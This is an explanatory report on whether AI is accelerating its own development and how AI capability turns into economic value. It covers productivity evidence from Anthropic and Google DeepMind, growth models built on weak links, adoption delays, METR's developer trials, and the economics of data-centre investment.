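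The last column matters because Anthropic probably did buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that faster researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic had a strong reason to expand its research compute as AI's help grew. Taking this into account, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since experiments use compute beyond that used in a model's final training. One could still credit the extra chips to AI, because AI made them worth buying, but acceleration that depends on buying more chips is not self-sustaining and would slow if the supply of chips did.

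Evidence on individual productivity only weakly supports the tenfold figure. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a boost of about 12-fold. If the boost rose from fourfold to 12-fold between April and early November, and the Epoch index rose by eight points over the same period, as its recent trend implies, the productivity gain would be about 14 per cent per index point, close to the threshold of 15 per cent. Counting labour as about half of research effort reduces that gain to 7 per cent.

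Such reports are hard to trust, though. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and found a median self-reported speed gain of 3x, but a gain of only 1.4x to 2x in the *value* of their work. People using AI do many extra tasks that they would not have thought worth the time before. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing.

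Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines such productivity claims more strictly. By its definition, a fourfold boost means that Anthropic would do equally well if it lost all AI help but its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was helping that much.

Records of finished work avoid some of the problems with surveys. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in a note that some of his METR colleagues dispute, estimates how much this increase in code would raise research output. If coding used to be half of a researcher's work, and coding and other work matter equally, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8,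 times the output. If AI also writes 1.8 times as many lines for the same function, output rises only 2.1 times.

A boost of two to three times in spring would have had to more than triple by October to match Cotra's estimate. That is possible, because Anthropic's models improved a great deal over those months. Alternatively, the pace may have less than doubled, or extra compute may account for more of the progress. The direct evidence on productivity fits the upper rows of the table better, though most of it is older than METR's assessment.

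### A different picture at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment.

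AI may have helped Google DeepMind even though the rate stayed steady. In Jones's equation, steady growth takes ever more research effort, and AI may have supplied effort that the company would otherwise have had to get by hiring. But the help was not enough to raise the pace, even at a company with enormous computing resources, so it is risky to treat Anthropic's speed-up as typical of the industry.

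Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different account in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The accounts may differ because AI's contribution grew quickly that autumn, or because he was counting any useful help from AI, whereas the October report was about whether progress had sped up. For the period up to October, the measured index is better evidence than his general remark.

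### Can researchers do without more experiments?

The deepest disagreement is over how well ideas can replace compute. In a ten-day research project, people might work for five days and wait for experiments for the other five. If AI makes the people ten times as fast and nothing else changes, the project takes 5.5 days, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace. Under Cotra's square-root rule, the same tenfold boost makes research 3.2 times as fast, on the assumption that faster thinking can partly replace experiments, perhaps by helping researchers choose better experiments or run smaller ones.

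Published data cannot yet show which is closer to the truth. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. This shows that experiments are important, but not that compute is irreplaceable. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how easily developers substitute between labour and compute, using changes in their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

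METR's assessment is some evidence against a strict limit. If algorithms now improve three times as fast without extra compute for experiments, the ten-day project above cannot be a good description of Anthropic's research. The limit could still exist if Anthropic added a lot of compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

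Compute could also limit how much new algorithms help after researchers find them. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and compute. With compute at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the developer has more compute. A milder version of this limit would fit the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that many improvements help mainly at large scale.

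### When money closes the loop

Revenue from better AI can also pay for more compute. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues developed a general theory of these feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They treat algorithms, chips and data as stocks that can each speed up the growth of the others. Together, the loops can make progress accelerate even if none is strong enough to do so alone.

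Cunningham and colleagues apply this theory to AI developers and add up the strengths of three feedback loops. In the first, AI helps improve the algorithms used to build better AI. In the other two, revenue pays for training compute and data, and for the compute that researchers use. If the strengths were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, their total of 1.1 would be enough for acceleration, although the algorithm loop would fizzle out alone. In this model, the loops can increase the supply of compute, so a shortage need not be permanent.

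However, the loops through revenue are slower, because a new chip factory takes years to build, while a developer can start using a better algorithm within weeks. Investment may also depend more on investors' hopes than on revenue, which could strengthen the loops for a while and then break them.

### Judgment and the easy parts of research

AI helps much more with some parts of research than with others. Models generally beat human experts on well-defined optimisation problems when the humans have eight to 40 hours, but they seldom succeed at complex debugging. Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon do so.

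This unevenness could produce what Cunningham and his co-authors call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model costs 100 units, and AI can make only half of that cheaper. AI can then at best cut the cost to 50, so progress is quick at first but stalls as the reducible half runs out. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Software that already gets 50 per cent of the possible speed out of a chip can only become twice as fast. One would expect a year of rapid progress at Anthropic both in a growth spurt and at the start of a lasting acceleration.

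Whether the spurt ends depends on whether AI learns to do the remaining parts, including choosing what to try next. Some evidence suggests that it is learning. Anthropic compared research decisions made by people and by Claude, and found that the models released in 2025 beat the people half of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time. The comparison covers only individual decisions, not whole research programmes. Other researchers let AI run projects by itself and found weaknesses in both its judgment and its execution.

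### Faster at what?

For the loop to work, AI only needs to be good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish a narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from a broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. The narrow capability could accelerate while the broad one kept improving at its old pace. Models would then make very rapid progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and much slower progress at running a department or judging a policy.

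METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, so the evidence so far concerns narrow capability. This fits Epoch AI's finding that progress has sped up mostly in programming and mathematics. The poor results on real office work are a reason not to assume that progress in broad capability has also doubled in pace. If broad capability is improving more slowly than narrow capability, the feedback loops through revenue would also be weaker, since most customers pay for broad capability.

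Data could be one cause of such a split. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better selection of training text. AI can supply such data much more easily for programming than for work that is slow to judge. But an AI that is excellent only at optimising algorithms might still find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with every kind of work.

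### How short can a cycle get?

Most models leave out a limit that Ord calls the generation time, which is the time between one generation of AI and the next. A new AI cannot help design its successor until it has been trained, tested and deployed. If that takes at least three months, there can be at most four generations a year. If each generation were ten times as efficient as the last, efficiency could grow up to 10,000-fold a year, but it could not become infinite on a particular date unless the generation time shrank rapidly towards zero.

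Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. If the yearly improvement is *A* × log *A*, then *A* grows as a double exponential. Starting from 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. Economists' usual equations leave out this possibility because they raise *A* to a fixed power, and any power above 1 makes *A* infinite at a finite date.

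The time it takes to produce each new generation of models affects the end of an acceleration more than its beginning. Much useful progress doesn't have to wait for a new model, because researchers can improve the software around an existing one within days. Even if the time between generations stays fixed, a few large steps could change AI's capability more than the past decade has.

### The measurement that would decide

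The disputes are about how much a gain in capability raises the rate of algorithmic progress when staff and compute stay the same. A developer could measure this by randomly assigning research teams to an older or a newer model, giving them equal budgets for experiments and inference, and asking them to make the training of a test model more efficient. Under the September calibration, the loop is strong enough if each extra point on the Epoch index makes the teams at least 15 per cent more productive.

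Varying the compute budget as well would test whether experiments are the bottleneck. If the newer model helped only the teams with plenty of compute, they would be. If all the teams made large gains that soon levelled off, that would suggest a growth spurt. The developer could then score the resulting test models on both checkable problems and work that people have to judge, to see whether the gains were narrow or broad.

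Such a trial would be expensive because it would use scarce researchers and chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper substitutes, such as using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. They also ask developers to publish how much they spend on running AI for research, on which they found no data. AI's effect on research changes as models improve, so developers would need to repeat the measurement with each new generation of models.

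## How capability becomes economic value

Even if AI rapidly speeds up its own development, it adds little to the economy until people in other industries use it to produce more, or to produce the same things for less. Economists usually estimate that gain by adding up the savings on each task.

### Adding up the savings

The method multiplies three numbers: the share of the economy's work that AI could affect, the share of that work where using AI is profitable, and the share of the cost that AI saves there. The product is the rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a task makes up 1 per cent of the economy's costs and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, the same workers and machines can produce about 0.1 per cent more.

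Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, applied the method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, that automating 23 per cent of those would pay within ten years, and that AI would cut their cost by about 14 per cent:

20% × 23% × 14% ≈ 0.6%

In June 2026 Daron Acemoglu still expected a gain of only about 0.55 per cent over the whole decade, or less than 0.1 per cent a year, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

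Other economists get much larger estimates from the same method. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also uses Acemoglu's framework, but counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

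Acemoglu's estimate that AI would pay for itself on 23 per cent of exposed tasks now looks especially dated. It came from a study of computer vision, the automatic analysis of images, where a firm often had to pay for a custom-built system before it saved any money. A firm can use a general-purpose language model without building one, and the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. If AI paid for itself on 80 per cent of the exposed tasks and nothing else changed, the gain would be 2.2 per cent. Cheaper computing alone may not raise the share that far, because firms must still pay people to check the work and fit AI into their procedures.

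Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a similar formula with figures for 2026. Their paper comes from the research institute of Anthropic, which sells AI. They estimate the rise in TFP by multiplying four numbers: labour's share of income, the share of labour's tasks that AI affects, how often people use AI for those tasks, and the logarithm of the productivity gain each time. In mid-2026 AI affected about 14 per cent of tasks, and they assume that people used it for a tenth of that work. With a logarithmic gain of 0.35, which corresponds to a 30 per cent fall in cost, the rise in TFP is

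0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

They then assume three sets of values for 2030. In the table, the mid-2026 gains follow from their formulas, and the 2030 gains are their full results. All gains are relative to an economy without AI.

| | Tasks AI affects | How often people use it for them | Fall in cost when they do | Gain in TFP | Gain in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 26–36% | About 0.3% | About 1% |
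| 2030, modest change | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 2030, substantial change | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| 2030, extreme change | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% | 32.4% |

GDP rises more than TFP because firms also add capital, such as data centres, to do the automated work. The extreme scenario's GDP gain is 20 times the modest scenario's, although none of its inputs is more than three times as large. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and leave out advances in robotics.

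The time AI saves on each task is hard to measure. Anthropic had Claude estimate how much time users saved through their conversations with it, and calculated that existing models could add 1.8 per cent a year to American labour productivity for a decade, or about 20 per cent in total. The calculation left out time that people spend on the task outside the conversation. Anthropic later roughly halved the estimate to allow for failures, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. When businesses sent Claude work through their own software, it succeeded on about 60 per cent of tasks that take less than an hour and 45 per cent of those that take more than five hours. Korinek and colleagues assume a gain per task only about a quarter as large as Anthropic's conversations suggest, which is closer to the results of field trials.

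### Weak links

Multiplying average savings works well while the savings are small. When they are large, the tasks that AI cannot do increasingly limit the total gain, just as waiting for experiments can limit the pace of research. An insurance assessor who spends half of each day inspecting damaged houses can handle at most twice as many claims if AI makes the paperwork instant. Automating 90 per cent of the assessor's working time would allow ten times as many claims, and automating 99 per cent would allow a hundred times as many, so most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

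Economists call the remaining tasks weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which ones to invert.

How much weak links limit a whole economy's output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how readily people shift from one task to another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one engine. If it is anywhere below 1, output stays finite even with an unlimited supply of one task. At 1 or above, that unlimited supply would make output infinite.

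Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some set of tasks. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP and the elasticity is *σ*, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP. The calculation assumes that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, or half of what workers earn. The first two columns of results follow from its formula.

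| Elasticity | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work | The same, if displaced workers do the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 406% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, and Korinek and colleagues use 0.5. The formula gives low figures partly because it holds all other work constant, as if people displaced by AI stopped working. The last column shows the gain if they move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, which changes the exponent to 1/(1 − *σ*). Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the gain would probably start near the lower figure and rise towards the higher one. Even then, infinite cognitive work would not quite double output at Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity.

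### Growth with weak links

Jones and Tonetti also built a model of how automation changes growth over time. Firms can do each task with labour or machines, and they switch to machines when machines become cheaper. Part of the economy's output pays for research, which improves the machines. Automation raises output, which pays for more research and more automation.

To set the model's values, they used ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when firms automated each one. They call this measurement "heroic". By their estimate, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. If automation had stopped in 1950, the economy would have lost 87 per cent of its later TFP growth, or 57 per cent if the elasticity were 0.1. Machines improve faster than people, so growth comes mainly from giving machines more tasks.

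They then simulated two futures. In the first, the productivity of machines keeps rising 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people, as it has in American business. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been on the old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year. Growth then exceeds 6 per cent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, so the model stops being realistic some time before then.

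Growth explodes in the model if, approximately,

(growth in workers' own productivity + automation rate / (1 − *σ*)) / GDP growth > 1

The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With a rate of 1.7 per cent, the result is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7) / 3, or just under 1. With the computer industry's rate of 4 per cent, it is about 2. A rate slightly above 1.7 per cent would cross the threshold of 1, but growth would then speed up very slowly.

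Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to the paper, argues that this history is a poor guide because AI can now learn many different tasks, whereas earlier machines each did one. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this change. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical human worker around 2030 and the economy to grow by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, because the slow improvement of human workers no longer limits growth once machines can do every task the economy needs.

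That conclusion follows from the model, but the date is doubtful. Bayesian Investor assumes that the fast progress on METR's software tasks will carry over to physical work, but METR expects time horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti's two futures are only rough guides. The slower one assumes that AI will resemble the last 70 years of machinery, and the faster one assumes that machines for nursing and bricklaying will improve as quickly as computers did.

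### When growth explodes

Other models make similar assumptions but put more weight on full automation. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that growth could explode if AI took over every task in both production and research. They also warned that a few tasks left unautomated could prevent this. Charles Jones later wrote the weak-links paper with Tonetti, and the two results are different cases of one theory.

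*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, compares AI workers to a growing population. More people used to produce more ideas and output, which supported more people, until richer families began having fewer children. AI workers could restore that loop because a richer economy can build more of them. The paper considers nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks, and concludes that explosive growth is plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) adds an investment loop. Investors pay for chips and better algorithms, the resulting effective compute determines how many tasks AI can automate, and the extra output funds further investment.

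Full automation does not guarantee an explosion. A technical note from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving describes how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its machines:

growth of machines = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − wear

If a dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, the economy reinvests 20 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of the machines wear out each year, the stock of machines grows 5 per cent a year. If machines become cheap enough that a dollar's worth produces $2 a year, the stock grows 35 per cent a year. Growth therefore keeps accelerating only if machines keep getting better or cheaper. Shortages of land, energy or materials could also limit growth, and machines cannot simply make more land.

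The models therefore differ mainly in their assumptions about whether and how soon machines will do the last essential tasks, including physical ones, and whether anything machines cannot reproduce will limit growth.

Growth could still be very fast for a few years without full automation. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP grows 15.4 per cent a year by 2030 even though AI does only cognitive work. This happens because adoption is rapid, with AI's share of all tasks rising from 1.4 per cent in mid-2026 to 30 per cent three and a half years later.

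### Why adoption takes time

Factories adopted electricity much more slowly than that. Around 1900, a typical American factory had one large steam engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but left the work much as before.

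The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. The economic historian Paul David described this change in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power for factory machinery in 1899 and about half by 1920, some four decades after the first central power stations opened. Manufacturing productivity then rose quickly in the 1920s. The delay was partly sensible, because owners had little reason to rebuild a working factory before it wore out.

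Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics, which first understate and then overstate the gain. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. For example, a firm whose 100 workers make 100 products a day might move five of them to redesigning its procedures around AI, reducing output to 95. The statistics would show a 5 per cent fall in productivity, because they count the five workers' hours but not the procedures they are creating. If the same 100 workers later made 115 products a day, the statistics would show a sudden rise but omit the earlier investment that made it possible.

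The J-curve explains how a valuable technology can take years to show up in productivity figures. A useless technology would not show up either, so weak figures are not evidence that a boom is coming.

### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption, which can happen only as fast as people and institutions change. They point out that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

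Critics reply that AI could do much of the work of adoption itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's old database, draft new procedures and train the staff. New firms could also organise themselves around AI without waiting for established ones to change.

Which side is right depends on what is delaying each use. If a company lacks software or instructions, better AI can probably shorten the delay. If it needs a regulator's approval, or someone to accept legal responsibility for mistakes, a more capable model may help with the paperwork but cannot give the approval. By the logic of weak links, these requirements become the main cause of delay once every other step speeds up. AI will probably spread faster than electricity did in software and office work, but much more slowly in medicine and law.

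AI is already widely used, but only for a small share of work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* cites a 2026 survey in which one in five American workers said that AI now did work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. Korinek and colleagues cite a census survey in which 18 per cent of firms used AI in late 2025, but for few of their tasks. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* cites another survey, in which only 36 per cent of workers thought they had proper training in AI. Firms can improve training fairly quickly, so today's limited use does not show that use will stay limited.

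### Faster, or only apparently faster?

People who use AI often misjudge how much it helps. In a trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, a project to reproduce most of a web browser in JavaScript.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by about 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent interval 2 to 39 per cent). The trial covered experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, so it provides little evidence about beginners or today's agents. The developers' misjudgment matters more now than the slowdown, because much of the evidence that AI helps workers still relies on self-reports.

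METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who returned from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took about 4 per cent less (METR, 2026). Both confidence intervals included zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns against treating the 18 per cent as METR's new finding, because METR considers the data unreliable.

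The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without it. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. Some developers ran several agents at once, so the time they recorded for one task included work on another.

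The estimates are probably too low because they leave out the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. METR thinks AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. Developers' reluctance to work without AI shows that they value it, but they may be misjudging its effect, as the developers in the first trial did when they thought it was helping them.

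Even a reliable measure of speed would not show economic value. A developer who finishes each task in 18 per cent less time can complete 22 per cent more tasks, but customers gain nothing if the extra code waits for review or adds features that nobody wants. Finding out whether faster tasks lead to more output requires looking at whole firms or the whole economy.

### What the productivity data show

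In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that the gains had begun to appear. Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that American productivity rose about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice the 1.4 per cent average of the previous decade. The number of jobs added that year was revised down from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace. He concluded that the country was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase". Geek Way's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* discusses his bet with the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8 per cent a year in the 2020s.

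AI probably explains only part of the rise. The Decoder notes that the data are noisy and spending on AI infrastructure may account for some of the GDP growth. Productivity can also rise for a year because firms stop hiring while their sales stay steady. The values Korinek and colleagues use for mid-2026 imply that AI had raised GDP by only about 1 per cent in total since 2024, so AI is unlikely to have produced most of a 1.3-point jump in 2025 alone.

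Epoch AI estimates that official figures have also understated American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. But this income comes from selling AI chips, so it doesn't show whether the firms using those chips have become more productive.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the asset manager Apollo, makes the opposite case. He wrote in October 2026 that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech", as Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports. He examined the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, without the seven biggest technology firms. Profit margins and revenue per worker appeared flat at the other 493. Slok thinks cheaper models may not change this, because business depends heavily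 on judgment, trust and accountability.

His figures are good evidence that AI has not yet made ordinary companies much more profitable, but weaker evidence that it has not made them more productive. If every insurer handles claims more cheaply, competition can force them all to cut their prices, so customers gain while margins stay flat. Revenue per worker can also stay flat if each worker handles more claims at a lower price. Slok (2026), in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, observes that these companies are also spending heavily on AI, which lowers their margins before any benefit arrives. Apollo's *Waiting for the AI J-Curve* says that AI may or may not follow such a curve, in which costs come before benefits.

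Flat profit margins would also not yet show whether AI's rise will be slow or steep. All three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios start from the same mid-2026 values, with AI doing 1.4 per cent of the economy's work, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. By mid-2028, their adoption curves imply that AI does less than 3 per cent of the work in the modest scenario, about 5 per cent in the substantial one and 12 per cent in the extreme one. Surveys of how often workers use AI, and for which tasks, could reveal a gap that large well before company profits do.

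## Whether AI investment will be repaid

A large AI data centre takes about two years to build, so companies are spending now on a guess about demand in 2028 and later, before they know how quickly businesses will adopt AI. Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres. According to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, four of them spent just over $210 billion on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips (capital expenditure, or capex) in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

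| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Company's guidance for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion |

Not all of this spending is on AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only about $51 billion of the company's total. But AI is the main reason for the increase, which analysts have repeatedly underestimated. In September 2025 they expected these four companies and Oracle to spend $495 billion in 2027, and by October 2026 they expected $1.13 trillion, according to *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*, a presentation from the asset manager Apollo (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026).

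### What customers pay

In July 2026 Bittencourt (2026), who leads a research group at Apollo, put worldwide spending on AI services at $250 billion a year, and called that figure generous. It is about a third of the four companies' capex, but the equipment will bring in revenue for several years, so its cost should be spread over that time. If $730 billion of equipment lasts six years, it costs about $120 billion a year. A further $1 trillion of spending in 2027, which Fitzgerald thinks likely, would add about $170 billion a year, excluding electricity and any profit. Revenue therefore has to keep rising quickly to cover the cost of equipment that companies have bought or plan to buy.

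Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew 47 per cent over the previous quarter, compared with 144 per cent the quarter before. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion of the third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure, and had an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit in the second quarter. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

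OpenAI's finances look weaker than Anthropic's. Slok (2026) estimates that the two companies' average profit margin in the first half of 2026 was minus 59 per cent. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, so OpenAI was probably losing more than a dollar for every dollar of sales. However, Slok's figure for OpenAI is an estimate for the first quarter.

*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter and that revenue at Microsoft's cloud service Azure grew 48 per cent. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Some of this revenue comes from AI developers that are spending investors' money, so that portion is weaker evidence of demand than payments from ordinary businesses.

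### What a gigawatt has to earn

The cost of a single data centre gives a clearer test. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Accountants spread the building cost over the years that the assets stay useful, which they call depreciation. Over six years, the yearly cost is

38 / 6 + 0.9 ≈ $7.2 billion

and over four years it is

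38 / 4 + 0.9 = $10.4 billion

Google spreads the cost of its servers and networking equipment over six years, and that of its data centres over seven to 40 years. Servers and networking equipment make up about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure.

The simple sum overstates the cost by treating buildings as if they wore out with the chips. It also understates it by giving investors no return. Epoch AI corrects for both with the formula that banks use for a mortgage, in which each yearly payment covers part of the loan and the interest on the rest:

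yearly payment = cost × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

Here *r* is the yearly return that investors require and *n* is the number of years the asset lasts. In Epoch AI's model, the payment is about 24 per cent of the purchase price for servers and 13 per cent for buildings. The whole data centre then costs $8.5 billion a year. The cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

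At recent prices, a data centre easily pays for itself. OpenAI paid roughly $13 billion a gigawatt for computing in 2025. An owner who could charge that every year and paid $0.9 billion a year in running costs would recover the $38 billion in a little over three years. The next table shows what happens if the rent starts at $13 billion and then falls. It ignores interest and any return to investors.

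| Yearly fall in rent | Earned after three years | Earned after six years | Time to recover $38 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $36 billion | $73 billion | 3.1 years |
| 10% | $33 billion | $56 billion | 3.6 years |
| 25% | $27 billion | $37 billion | 6.5 years |
| 33% | $25 billion | $30 billion | Never |

The last row shows what we would expect if chips were plentiful. Chip performance per dollar improves about 1.49-fold a year, so each year a new competitor can buy the same computing power for a third less, and owners of older data centres have to match its prices. In early 2026, however, rents rose about 30 per cent because chips were scarce. A company that builds at today's prices is therefore betting that the shortage will last for most of the time it needs to recover its money.

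A chip's useful life also depends partly on price, because a chip that still works after six years may earn less than its electricity and maintenance cost. The six-year rule is reasonable while old chips are easy to rent out, but too optimistic if that changes.

### From the data centre to the customer's bill

Apollo also puts the yearly cost of a gigawatt at about $7 billion, but estimates that end users must pay $20 billion (reported in Pringle, 2026, *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist*). The difference covers the margins of three kinds of company: the cloud company that owns the data centre, the developer that trains the model, and the seller that builds a product on it. If each keeps 30 per cent of its sales, the cloud company charges $10 billion, the developer about $14 billion and the seller about $20 billion. These margins also have to cover the developers'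 staff.

Apollo expects the world to have about 100 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by the end of 2028. At $20 billion a gigawatt, that capacity requires $2 trillion a year. Apollo gives a range of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

Small changes to the assumptions move the figure outside that range. If the equipment lasted four years and margins stayed the same, users would need to pay about $30 billion a gigawatt, or $3 trillion in all. If developers sold everything directly to users, eliminating one margin, just under $15 billion a gigawatt would be enough. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell a great deal directly, so the lower figure may be more accurate for them.

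### Why the forecasts are so far apart

Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, estimates that the AI industry will need nearly $780 billion in revenue in 2030 to cover its costs and pay investors the return they require. He expects revenue of only $660 billion. The bank UBS expects over $3.1 trillion that year.

| Source | Figure | What it measures | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
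| Apollo | $1.5–2 trillion by the end of 2028 | Revenue *needed* from end users worldwide | 2.3- to 2.6-fold |
| UBS | Over $3.1 trillion in 2030 | Revenue *expected* from AI | 1.3-fold |
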